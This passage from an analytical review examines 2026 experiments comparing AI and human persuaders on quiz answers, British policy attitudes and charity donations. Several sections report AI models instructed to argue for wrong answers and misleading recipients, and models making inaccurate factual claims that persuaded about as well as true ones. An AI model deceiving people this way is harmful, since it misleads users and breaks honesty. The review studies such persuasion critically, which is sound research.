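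The forecasting questions were harder to score because nobody knew the right answers at the time of the quiz. To measure compliance, Schoenegger and colleagues treated the recent trend as the right answer and assumed that a persuader told to be truthful had argued for it. They also had Claude read the conversations and classify what each persuader had actually argued, which raised the overall AI advantage slightly, to 8.8 points. The advantage was 7.8 points without the forecasts and 7.4 without the 12 easiest questions, so the overall result hardly depends on these choices.

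### Right answers and wrong ones

Accuracy, the share of questions recipients answered correctly, is a better measure of how much the persuaders helped or harmed them. For forecasts, accuracy depends on what happened two weeks later. The figures in parentheses are percentage-point differences from the people who took the quiz alone.

| Persuader argued for | Alone | With a human | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
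| the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 82.4% (+12.2) |
| the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% (−7.8) | 55.1% (−15.1) |

When Claude argued for the wrong answer, recipients got 44.9% of the questions wrong, compared with 29.8% for people working alone. Claude's arguments raised the error rate by about half, though most answers were still correct.

Claude lowered accuracy when arguing for wrong answers by slightly more points than it raised accuracy when arguing for right ones, but the difference was not significant. As a share of the answers it could have changed, Claude corrected more than it made wrong. Without help, about 30% of answers would have been wrong, and Claude corrected the equivalent of two-fifths of these. About 70% would have been right, and it turned roughly a fifth of these into mistakes.

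The solo group is an imperfect comparison because its members could move on from each question after 20 seconds, while everyone else had to stay for at least two minutes. If the extra time alone helped people find the right answer, the truthful effects in the table are a little too large and the deceptive ones too small. This would affect the results for both the human persuaders and Claude, so it doesn't explain Claude's lead.

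Claude's lead in compliance was 10.3 percentage points in deception and 3.5 in truthful persuasion, partly because the human persuaders already reached 85% when they argued for the right answer, which left Claude at most 15 points to gain. Schoenegger and colleagues removed the 12 questions that more than 90% of the solo group had answered correctly. In an analysis that adjusted for the difficulty of the remaining 42, the odds that participants complied were 54% higher with Claude than with the human persuaders when arguing for the right answer, and 64% higher when arguing for the wrong one. These leads are similar, so the experiment gives little reason to think that Claude was especially good at deception.

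Claude's lead in truthful persuasion is also less secure than its lead in deceptive persuasion. On the same 42 questions, a simple comparison of average compliance rates puts Claude 2.7 points ahead, which isn't significant (p = .113), but the lead is significant in the analysis adjusted for difficulty (p = .003). The lead in deceptive persuasion was significant in both analyses.

The last of the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had a similar pattern. Either GPT-5 or another participant advised people on five two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. On the fifth question, the persuader always argued against the recipient's first answer. When arguing for the correct answer, GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time and the humans 65%. When arguing for the wrong answer, GPT-5 succeeded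 63% of the time and the humans 33%. GPT-5's lead was larger for wrong answers (30 points) than for correct ones (13 points), but the difference between the two leads was not statistically significant.

Jones and colleagues also report that GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time across all five questions, compared with 65% for humans. Like the compliance rates above, these figures include cases where the persuader argued for what the recipient already believed. In first conversations where the two disagreed, GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time and humans 50%.

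Chatting with a persuader also made people more confident in their answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 66.5 in the solo group, 75.3 among people who chatted with a human, and 78.9 among people who chatted with Claude. But the effects of Claude's truthful and deceptive attempts on accuracy roughly canceled out, so its recipients averaged about 69% correct, slightly below the solo group.

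### A lead that shrank with every question

Claude's advantage was largest at the start of the quiz. Schoenegger and colleagues fitted a straight line to compliance over the ten questions and found that Claude began about 13 points ahead of the humans. Its compliance then fell by about 1 point with each further question, while that of the human persuaders stayed level. By the tenth question, nine steps later, the remaining lead was about

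13 − 9 × 1 = 4 points.

The overall advantage of 7.6 points is therefore an average that depends on the length of the quiz. With three questions, it would probably have been above 10 points. If the linear decline continued, the lead would disappear around the fourteenth question, but the experiment can't show whether this would happen. Recipients might instead settle on how far to trust Claude.

Part of the decline seems to come from recipients noticing that Claude was arguing for a wrong answer. Once they had noticed, compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, about the average for the human persuaders. Some wrong answers were easy to spot, such as the claim that the first person on the moon was "Lassie Armstrong". But the researchers didn't control who noticed or when. People with more general knowledge are both more likely to notice a false argument and harder to mislead afterwards, which could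 account for some of the drop.

It is puzzling that compliance with the human persuaders didn't fall, since they had to defend the same absurd answers. Suspicion of AI may explain the difference, as 91% of Claude's recipients realized that they were talking to an AI. However, 51% of the people with a human partner believed the same, and they complied about as much as the rest of that group. Their compliance also didn't drop significantly after a persuader argued for a wrong answer. This suggests that the cause was something in the way Claude wrote, though the groups were too small to settle the question.

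Claude's messages may have become predictable. The researchers had a newer Claude model count repetitive phrasings and rhetorical habits in each persuader's messages, and it found an average of 5.3 for Claude and 3.1 for the humans. Claude also wrote far more, which left more room for repetition, so the difference in style may be smaller than these counts suggest.

Jones and colleagues tested more directly whether people learn to distrust an unreliable model. In their third experiment, GPT-4.5 argued for the right answers to four questions with some students and for wrong answers with others. On a fifth question, it tried to talk all of them out of a correct answer they were confident about. When the researchers revealed the right answer after every conversation, the model succeeded with 67% of the students it had helped and 21% of those it had misled. When they didn't reveal the answers,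 it succeeded with 38% of the students it had helped and 48% of those it had misled, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The students discounted the model only after someone told them it had been wrong. Schoenegger and colleagues' recipients learned the right answers only after the quiz, yet they grew more resistant. A likely explanation is that they could check some of Claude's claims against what they already knew, because 12 of the 54 questions were very easy. Jones and colleagues had chosen questions that people get right only about half the time. But this may not fully explain the difference. Students who received no feedback accepted 81% of the model's true claims on the first four questions and only 48% of its false ones, so they often recognized false claims, yet they trusted the model no less on the fifth question. In everyday use, where people mostly ask about things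 they don't know, an AI's lead over human persuaders might therefore fade more slowly than it did in the quiz.

The humans' level performance has a parallel in the comparison of GPT-5 with humans. When recipients got feedback after each question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of them on the last question if it had been right on all the earlier ones, and 55% if it had been right on half. The figures for human persuaders were 51% and 45%, a difference that wasn't significant. People seem to adjust their trust based on past accuracy more for an AI than for a stranger. That hurts an AI that has to argue for wrong answers half the time, as Claude did, but it would help one that is nearly always right and deceives only once.

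### A second model

For the second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues recruited 374 people to take the quiz with DeepSeek v3 and 185 to take it alone. They replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. They recruited no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment, using only the two question types that both experiments shared. The table shows compliance on those questions.

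| Persuader argued for | Human | DeepSeek v3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| the right answer | 89.8% | 91.9% | 94.0% |
| the wrong answer | 28.2% | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Overall | 59.3% | 62.6% | 67.2% |

DeepSeek's overall advantage over the humans, 3.2 points, was not significant, but its advantage of about 6.5 points in deception was. The overall result doesn't show that DeepSeek and the humans were equally persuasive. If compliance varied as much with human persuaders as with DeepSeek, the 95% interval for the overall difference runs from about −0.4 to 6.8 points, which includes a lead nearly as large as Claude's.

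More importantly, recipients weren't randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human. The two groups took part in different experiments, and DeepSeek's recipients were about three years older on average. They may also have been better at trivia or more used to chatbots. Claude's lead over DeepSeek was statistically significant overall, but that comparison wasn't randomized either. The new solo group makes it possible to soundly estimate how far DeepSeek moved people, but not how human persuaders would have done with the same recipients. The evidence that AI beat people in this quiz therefore comes mainly from Claude.

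### Did confident wording make the difference?

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models persuaded people partly by sounding certain. The humans used hedges, such as "perhaps" and "might", about 40% more often than the models, which used many more maximizers, such as "absolutely" and "completely". In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate factor, maximizers accounted for part of Claude's advantage. This fits older research in which people took a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. It could also explain the shrinking lead, because an adviser who is certain and wrong loses more credibility than one who was only guessing.

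The evidence that sounding certain makes a persuader more effective is fairly weak, because the wording may be a result of persuasion rather than its cause. If a recipient starts to agree, for instance, the persuader might reply that they are "absolutely" right. Bai and colleagues' analysis of readers' impressions has the same weakness. A better test would randomly instruct the same model to sound certain or tentative while giving the same reasons.

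The word lists are also crude. The list of maximizers has only eight words. It includes "ultimately", which needn't express certainty, but leaves out "definitely", which Claude used several times in the sample conversations. "Largely" counts as both a hedge and a booster (the researchers' third category, for words that strengthen a claim).

DeepSeek had no clear overall lead over the human persuaders. An exploratory analysis suggests that its confident wording made it more persuasive, but that other differences from the humans canceled out this benefit.

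Claude also wrote longer messages, averaging 29 words to the humans' 13, and sent more of them. The cleaned data contain 9,027 messages from Claude and 3,538 from the humans, although both had about the same number of recipients. Unless the cleaning removed a larger share of the human messages, Claude wrote more than five times as many words. It could use the extra words to add details, true or invented, that made an answer more believable. In one conversation about *The Scream*, Claude described the painting and mentioned that it had sold for about 120 million at auction.

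Schoenegger and colleagues add that Claude's more complex language may have signaled expertise. But by the usual readability formula, Claude wrote at a third-grade level and the humans at a second-grade level, a gap too small to distinguish an expert from a layperson. The amount of information is a more plausible explanation, especially since Hackenburg and colleagues later found that confident wording did not account for AI's lead in political conversations.

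### What the bonuses were worth

Each participant received £5, and the 50 most persuasive humans received another £10. The researchers considered this a strong incentive, and messages from participants suggested that they agreed.

But only about one in seven of the roughly 350 human persuaders could win the bonus, so it was worth about £1.40 ($1.80) per person on average, slightly less than the $2 that Bai and colleagues' writers could expect. Schoenegger and colleagues criticize earlier experiments for paying as little as $0.50 per successful attempt. At that rate, a human persuader who succeeded on six of the ten questions, the average in this quiz, would have earned $3.

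The timing of the reward weakened the incentive further. Winning over one more recipient earned a persuader nothing immediately, and it earned them money later only if it lifted them into the top 50, a ranking nobody could know during the quiz. Recipients waited even longer for a final score, because the forecasts didn't resolve until February 24.

Luck also affected who won. The humans succeeded on 85% of truthful attempts but only 35% of deceptive ones, so a persuader with seven truthful assignments out of ten could expect about seven successes, while one with three could expect five. A persuader who noticed this, or who had already failed on several questions, had less reason to keep trying.

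Larger or faster payments might have made the humans more persuasive, but probably only up to a point. The humans had at most three minutes per question, and the rules banned web searches and AI tools, so higher pay would not have helped someone who had never heard of Edvard Munch come up with a fact about Norwegian painting. One human persuader who had to argue that New Zealand lies southeast of Australia said only that it "sounds better". Claude could draw on general knowledge for every question, which may matter more than effort in a quiz.

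The experiment therefore shows that Claude was more persuasive than ordinary people with a modest financial incentive, on questions about which few recipients had strong convictions. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their ordinary persuaders similarly, but offered their most skilled persuaders prizes of up to £1,000 and gave them days or weeks to prepare.

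## AI against tournament winners, champion debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited better human persuaders than ordinary survey participants and paid them enough to make effort worthwhile. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran three experiments on political attitudes in Britain, with 16,088 conversations and 4,055 recipients, and a fourth on charitable donations. In the three political experiments, AI was more persuasive than every group of people, including world champion debaters who had known the topics for three weeks.

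### The conversations

Each conversation concerned one of ten British policies:

- returning historic objects such as the Parthenon Marbles
- abolishing the two-child limit on benefits
- allowing more immigration
- keeping the monarchy
- legalizing physician-assisted suicide
- banning social media for under-16s
- backing a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory
- toughening penalties for protesters who block roads, railways or energy sites
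- protecting controversial speech at universities
- raising the state pension age

The persuader always argued for the policy. Each statement also included a drawback of the policy, such as lost tourism income if museums gave up exhibits, so recipients knew about it from the start.

Recipients answered three questions rating their agreement from 0 to 100, and the software then randomly matched them with an AI or with a human who was online. They didn't know which they had. The two sides took turns writing for at most ten exchanges, and recipients could stop after the second. A typical conversation in the first experiment had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic.

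Most recipients took part several times, discussing a different policy each time. Conversations with the same recipient or the same persuader tend to have similar results, so two of them provide less information than two unrelated conversations. The statistical model accounted for both kinds of similarity, as well as the recipient's earlier opinion, the policy and the number of conversations the recipient had already had.

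Six models played the AI persuader at various points: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were prompted to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

### How the researchers found and prepared the humans

The random laypeople came from Prolific, an online survey company. They had no preparation, and the best tenth received a £10 bonus, so they resembled the human persuaders in the quiz experiment.

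To find more talented laypeople, the researchers held a tournament. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 people tried to persuade 2,634 recipients in 9,475 conversations, and those with the best estimated results advanced. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part. Some of them must have advanced partly through luck, but that luck didn't inflate their results in the main experiment, because the researchers scored them on new conversations with new recipients.

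The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They included 4 world champions and 11 continental champions, and had competed for an average of 8.9 years. They chose the policies by voting for the ones they expected to argue most persuasively, and the other human groups had to argue for the same policies.

In a later experiment, the researchers tested 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes.

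| Group | Persuaders | Hourly pay | Advance notice | Paid research | Practice conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | none | none | none |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days | none | about 13 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days | about 8 hours | about 5 |
| Canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days | none | none |

In each group except the random laypeople, the four best persuaders won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 times their effectiveness relative to the AI. Someone half as persuasive would get £7.50, and the debaters averaged about £8.50. This bonus avoids the main weakness of the incentive in the quiz, which rewarded only the top 50 persuaders.

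But nobody in these groups learned how much they had changed anyone's views. A debater could hold 18 conversations without finding out which arguments had worked, so the money rewarded effort and existing skill more than learning during the experiment.

### The AI's lead over each group

The table gives points on the 0–100 scale, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Human persuaders | Human effect | AI advantage |
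|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The two columns add up to the AI's effect, about 13 points in both experiments. That is 2.7 times the effect of the random laypeople and about 1.5 times that of the debaters. The interval for the AI's lead over the debaters excludes zero, with a lower bound of 3.1 points, and the AI was ahead on all ten policies.

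Selection and preparation clearly helped the humans. Tournament winners moved recipients 2.5 points further than random laypeople did. The experiment can't show how much of this difference came from talent, because the winners also had better pay, more practice and a few days to think about the topics. Years of competitive debating seem to have added little. The debaters moved recipients only 1.1 points further than the tournament winners did, a difference that chance could explain, even though the debaters had more time to prepare and had helped choose the policies.

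The canvassers' 6.9 points come from a separate experiment with its own AI and control groups, so the AI's lead over them is sound. But ranking the canvassers below the debaters or the tournament winners means comparing results across experiments, without random assignment.

Recipients dropped out slightly less often when talking to an AI. In the first experiment, 5.0% of matched recipients never gave a final opinion. The AI was still more persuasive than the humans under Lee bounds, which allow for the worst case. In the canvasser experiment, dropout did not differ between the groups.

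### Did any individual beat the AI?

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in each of the first two experiments, because an average can hide a few people who are much better than the rest. This produced 318 estimates for 275 people, since 43 debaters took part in both experiments. None of the estimates exceeded the AI's average. The highest was 9.9 points, for a debater who had received coaching, which was 4.0 points below the AI's average.

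That result depends partly on how the researchers made the estimates. The debaters had about 18 conversations each and the random laypeople about eight, which is very few for measuring one person's ability. Suppose recipients' opinions shift with a standard deviation of 20 points for reasons unrelated to the persuader. A persuader's average over 16 conversations would then have a standard error of 20/√16 = 5 points, so someone who really moves people by 8 points would often score as low as 3 or as high as 13. If all 318 results came from people like that, about seven would be above 18 by luck.

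To reduce this problem, the researchers used a method called shrinkage, which pulls each person's result toward the average of their group:

estimate = group average + w × (own result − group average)

The weight w is the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences in ability. If true abilities have a standard deviation of 2 points and luck adds one of 5, then

w = 2² / (2² + 5²) = 4/29 = 0.14.

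In a group that averages 8 points, a debater who scored 16 would get an estimate of 8 + 0.14 × 8 = 9.1.

Shrinkage gives better estimates for most people, because an extreme score after 16 conversations is mostly luck. But it would also underestimate the rare person who is exceptionally persuasive. With these invented numbers, a debater who truly moved people by 15 points would receive an estimate of about 9 on average, well below the AI's. So the fact that none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's is weaker evidence than it sounds that the AI was more persuasive than everyone.

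The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without shrinkage. Only 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's average at the 5% level, compared with the 16 or so that the researchers say chance alone would produce. That benchmark assumes that everyone was exactly as persuasive as the AI. If everyone was 5 points less persuasive, with the standard error used above, chance would produce only one or two such results, which is still close to three. There is no sign in the data of a hidden group of humans who beat the AI, but one or two such people can't be ruled out.

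Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the probability that a newly recruited persuader would beat the AI. It was below 0.1% for every group and highest for the tournament winners, at 0.09%. If the winners' abilities follow a bell curve, this implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. A curve fitted to 87 people describes the middle of the group well but people far outside it poorly, so the estimate is less reliable for an exceptionally persuasive person than for a typical tournament winner.

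### Coaching the debaters

People have become better at board games by studying AI systems that beat them. To test whether the same would happen with persuasion, the researchers invited the debaters back for a second experiment, and 43 returned.

They got a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it and read its prompt. They could also reread their own earlier conversations, see how much each had changed the recipient's views, and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. After two four-hour sessions with the tool, they argued for the same policies again with the same incentives.

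Coaching made their messages 19% longer and increased the number of checkable claims they made by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation. The coached group's persuasive effect was 9.7 points (95% interval 7.7 to 11.8), the highest of any human group, but the AI's was 4.1 points higher (2.5 to 5.7).

The debaters improved by only 1.0 point over their own earlier results (interval −0.5 to 2.5). Hackenburg and colleagues also say the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points, which makes the coaching look more useful, but the 6.0 comes from an analysis that combined the two experiments. In the first experiment alone, the AI led the debaters by 4.6 points, so measured from there, its lead shrank by only half a point.

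Every debater who returned was coached, so even a real gain could have come from extra practice rather than the coaching. By the end of preparation for the second experiment, they had spent about 16 paid hours on research and held about 25 live practice conversations, counting those in the first experiment. A longer course might have helped more, but eight hours with detailed feedback and the AI's prompt did not make them nearly as persuasive as the AI.

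### An AI that wrote as slowly as a person

In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply, which averaged 54 words. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test whether length and speed mattered, the researchers randomly assigned some recipients in the second experiment to a constrained AI, which had to write messages as short as the debaters' (the target was 51 words) and wait about as long before sending them (92 seconds).

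The delay was easy to program, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. Some wrote too much and others too little. The researchers therefore adjusted each model's target every day so that its average over the whole experiment would come out right:

next target = (goal − share collected × average so far) / (1 − share collected)

If the goal is an average of 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first half of the sample, its target for the second half is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words. The method matches only average length, so individual messages could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

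The constrained AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The full-speed AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the constrained one (2.8 to 5.5).

This is much better evidence of a tie than most of the earlier findings of no difference. The 90% interval for an equivalence test runs from about −1.4 to 1.4 points, which is within a margin of 2 points either way and is small compared with the debaters' 9.7-point effect. The experiment was too small, though, to show that the two were equal to within 1 point.

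Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, describes the second experiment as adding advantages for the humans and handicaps for the AI until the two were equally persuasive. Most of the change came from handicapping the AI. Coaching added perhaps 1 point to the debaters' effect, while the limits on length and speed took about 4 points from the AI's.

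Conversations with the slower AI averaged 6.4 exchanges, almost the same as the full-speed AI's 6.5 and more than the coached debaters' 4.7. People losing interest and leaving early therefore does not explain why the slower AI lost.

Because the researchers randomly assigned recipients to the full-speed or the constrained AI, either the constraint or chance must have caused the 4.2-point drop. But the constraint changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A short message has less room for evidence, examples and answers to objections, while a 92-second wait gives the recipient time to think of counterarguments or look at another browser tab. A fuller experiment would also include an AI that sends short messages immediately and one that sends long messages after a delay.

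Recipients' ratings suggest that length mattered more than the wait. On a 0–100 scale, they rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower than the full-speed AI for both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. Their ratings for feeling understood and for enjoying the conversation were 6 to 7 points lower, and they rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human-like. If the wait had been the main problem, enjoyment would probably have fallen at least as much as learning. However, recipients gave these ratings after the conversation, so being persuaded may have raised them.

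### Do more facts explain the lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's main strength was the amount of information it provided. They used an automated system to extract every checkable claim from the persuaders' messages and verify it with web searches. The full-speed AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12.

Across 13 conditions in the first two experiments, those with more claims had larger persuasive effects. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions (R² = 0.89). On that line, going from 5 to 10 claims predicted the same increase in persuasion as going from 20 to 40.

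That figure describes 13 averages. It doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of the variation in how much individual recipients changed their views, because averaging removes nearly all the differences between people. The conditions also differed in many ways besides the number of claims. The full-speed AI made more claims than the debaters, but it also wrote more words, replied faster and was trained on far more text about every topic, and any of these could produce a similar relationship between claims and persuasion.

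The researchers found the same pattern separately among the humans (R² = 0.89) and among the versions of the AI (R² = 0.90), so the line isn't just a gap between machines and people. But the first two experiments had only four human groups, and with four points an R² of 0.89 falls just short of statistical significance.

In another test, the researchers predicted recipients' final attitudes from the number of claims and whether the persuader was human. If claims account for the AI's lead, being human should make no difference once the number of claims is the same. With the constrained AI excluded, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than their number of claims predicted, with an interval from −3.0 to 1.1. That difference is small compared with the AI's actual lead, but the interval includes differences of up to 3 points that claims don't explain. The method also can't establish that more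 claims cause more persuasion, because recipients who are open to a policy may keep the conversation going and so hear more claims.

The tie between the constrained AI and the coached debaters doesn't fit the explanation well. The reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that the debaters made about 3 claims per conversation before coaching and 4.6 after it. The constrained AI made about 12. Judging by the difference between the full-speed and constrained AI, those extra claims should have made it about 3.6 points more persuasive than the debaters, but the confidence interval for its lead goes no higher than 1.6. When the researchers included the constrained AI in their test, the humans were 1.4 points *more* persuasive than their number of claims predicted, although this was not quite significant (−0.1 to 3.0).

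The number of words better fits the tie between the constrained AI and the coached debaters. Multiplying average message length by the average number of exchanges gives roughly 330 words per conversation for the constrained AI and 290 for the debaters, against about 1,900 for the full-speed AI. Perhaps persuasion depends on how much a persuader can explain, whether or not each sentence contains a checkable fact. Or the debaters may have chosen fewer but better facts, or related them more closely to what the recipient had said. These word counts are rough estimates from averages, so they can't settle which explanation is right.

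Researchers would have to vary the number of claims and the length of messages separately to distinguish their effects. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy beliefs, comes closer to this. One AI kept its replies as short as possible and wrote an average of 588 words per conversation. Another, which had to avoid facts, wrote 829 words but made only about 7 claims. The comparison isn't clean, because the second AI's prompt also ruled out reasoning and alternative explanations. No experiment has varied claims and length separately while including human persuaders.

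### True and false claims

Some models' claims were more accurate on average than those of the human persuaders, while other models' claims were far less accurate. This seems to have made little difference to how persuasive the models were, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

Recipients had little chance to check claims during a 14-minute chat. In the quiz experiment, persuaders were much less successful when they argued for wrong answers, but recipients had to choose the wrong answer itself and often knew the right one. A false figure about the cost of the monarchy is harder to spot, and it only has to support an opinion that is neither true nor false.

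The finding about accuracy is also a correlation. Nobody randomly assigned models to use true or false claims, so a model that makes more errors may differ from the others in style or in the policies it argues well. The automated fact-checker could also have hidden a real difference by marking some true claims as false and some false ones as true, which would make the two categories look more alike than they are. The result suggests that recipients did little to penalize errors, so a persuader who produces dozens of claims can benefit from them even if many are wrong, but it doesn't prove that lying works as well as telling the truth.

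### What remained after five to ten months

When the researchers contacted recipients again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, or about 5%.

The AI's lead therefore shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The ratio of the AI's effect to the human effect grew from 1.8 to almost five, but only because the human effect had nearly disappeared, so the ratio is a poor measure of the AI's lead.

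In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two studies used different models and policies, but together they suggest that most of the change fades within the first few weeks and the rest fades more slowly. A campaign that talks to voters a few days before an election could benefit from most of the AI's 13 points, while one that starts in the spring for an autumn vote would have to talk to the same people again.

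## AI against human writers and professional fundraisers in raising donations

Someone can agree that a charity does good work and still give it nothing. A recipient who half believes an argument, or wants to be polite, can move their rating on an attitude scale by ten points without giving anything up. Fundraising also calls for a different kind of persuasion, because many people already think well of a charity and only need a reason to act.

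In the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, the AI's effects on attitudes and on signing were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few conditions, and a 95% interval for the first runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5. But the two effects also appeared in different groups, with attitudes changing mainly among people who had not supported the petition and signing rising mainly among those who already had.

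Two papers from 2026 tested directly whether AI also raises more money than people do.

### Short appeals for cancer charities

For *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, write social media posts asking for donations to six American cancer research charities. People wrote competing posts under the same 280-character limit. In the first experiment, the human writers were 16 graduate students trained in behavioral science. The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts and compared them with new posts by 164 ordinary Americans. The writers of the ten posts that raised the most each received an extra $10.

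Each recipient saw six posts on one page, three by GPT-4.5 and three by people, each for a different charity. Recipients didn't know who had written them. They had a 10-cent bonus, which they could keep or divide among the charities as they liked. The table shows the average share of the bonus that each post received. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the reported significance tests.

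| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 16 graduate students | 164 laypeople |
| Recipients | 658 | 642 |
| Share per AI post | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| Share per human post | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| AI advantage, in percentage points | 1.5 (0.3 to 2.6) | 2.8 (0.9 to 4.7) |
| AI advantage, in cents | 0.15 | 0.28 |

GPT-4.5's posts raised about 12% more than the students' posts and 27% more than the laypeople's. Both differences are statistically significant but amount to a fraction of a cent. The stakes were so low that recipients gave away most of the bonus, about 81% in the first experiment and 71% in the second.

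The design can't show whether AI appeals increase giving overall, because all six posts competed for the same 10 cents. Suppose a recipient would give 8 cents whatever the posts said, split equally between the AI and human posts. If better writing moves half a cent from the human posts to the AI ones, the AI posts collect 4.5 cents and the human posts 3.5, but the total is still 8 cents. Measuring the effect on total giving would have required showing some recipients only AI posts, others only human posts, and a control group no appeal.

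The AI beat the laypeople by more than it beat the students, which may mean that the students were better writers, as the researchers suggest. But the two leads differ by only 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance, and the recipients came from separate samples. Neither experiment included professional copywriters, whom larger charities can afford to hire.

Length doesn't explain the AI's lead over the students, because its posts were shorter, averaging 36 words to their 39. The laypeople's posts averaged only 30 words. In both experiments, GPT-4.5 used longer words, more positive emotion and more moral language than the human writers. Neither experiment varied these features separately, so it's unclear whether any of them increased donations.

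Recipients also rated GPT-4.5's posts as more persuasive. In the first experiment, its lead in ratings was about twice its lead in donations, measured in standard deviations. A charity that used such ratings to choose its appeals would therefore have overestimated the gain in donations.

### Whether personalization helped

The researchers divided recipients into 24 groups by age, gender, political leaning and religiosity. Of the three posts from each kind of writer, one was generic, one addressed the recipient's own group, and one addressed an opposite group. For the opposite-group post, an older, conservative, religious man would see one meant for a young, liberal, non-religious woman.

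In the first experiment, personalized posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, they raised significantly more, receiving 13.7% of the bonus compared with 11.1% for generic posts. Caffier and colleagues think personalization worked better the second time because the laypeople wrote only for their own demographic group, whereas the students had to imagine several others.

The laypeople's familiarity with their readers could explain a change in the results for the human posts, but not for GPT-4.5's posts, which were the same in both experiments. Yet personalization seemed to help GPT-4.5's posts more in the second experiment, where the gain fell just short of significance (p = .059), than in the first (p = .765). Chance may therefore account for part of the difference between the experiments. Neither experiment found that personalization significantly changed the AI's lead over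 the human writers in donations.

Wrongly personalized posts raised less than correctly personalized ones in both experiments. In the second experiment, they received 11.0% of the bonus and generic posts received 11.1%, so those donations don't support the paper's description of wrongly personalized posts as consistently doing worse than both other kinds. Readers did rate GPT-4.5's wrongly personalized posts as clearly less persuasive than its generic ones.

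### Claude against professional canvassers

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm. Both tried to raise money for Save the Children. Between 2016 and 2023, the firm's canvassers had collected £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors.

The 2,888 recipients each had one text conversation, with the same blinding and the same kind of control group as in the political experiments. A typical fundraising conversation had five exchanges and took ten minutes. Everyone then received a £1 bonus and decided how much of it to give to Save the Children.

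One percentage point of a £1 bonus is a penny, so the effects convert directly into pence per person.

| Persuader | Recipients | Extra donation per person | Extra per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6p | £66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3p | £213 |
| AI advantage | – | 14.7p | £147 |

Claude raised about 3.2 times as much as the canvassers, after subtracting what people gave without an appeal. This ratio is much less certain than the difference in pence, because it depends on the small control group of 341 people. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, estimated the canvassers' effect at 6.4p, with a 95% interval from 0.0p to 12.8p. If their effect were 12.8p and Claude's lead were still 14.7p, Claude would be about twice as effective as the canvassers.

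The earlier version also estimated Claude's effect at 17.2p and its lead at 10.8p (6.4p to 15.1p), although it used almost the same conversations. The size of the lead therefore depends somewhat on the analysis, but Claude was clearly ahead in both versions.

Its lead was also larger than GPT-4.5's in the experiments with posts. Adding up the three posts of each kind, GPT-4.5 received 4.5% more of the bonus than the students and 8.4% more than the laypeople. Conversation may be part of the reason. In *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, 1,949 Americans divided $1 between their favorite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation. A conversation with an AI increased giving to the foundation by 45.9% relative to the control group, and a static AI message by 28.7%. That experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether conversation helps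 an AI more than it helps a person. The models, charities and stakes also differed between the experiments with posts and the one with canvassers.

### More givers and larger gifts

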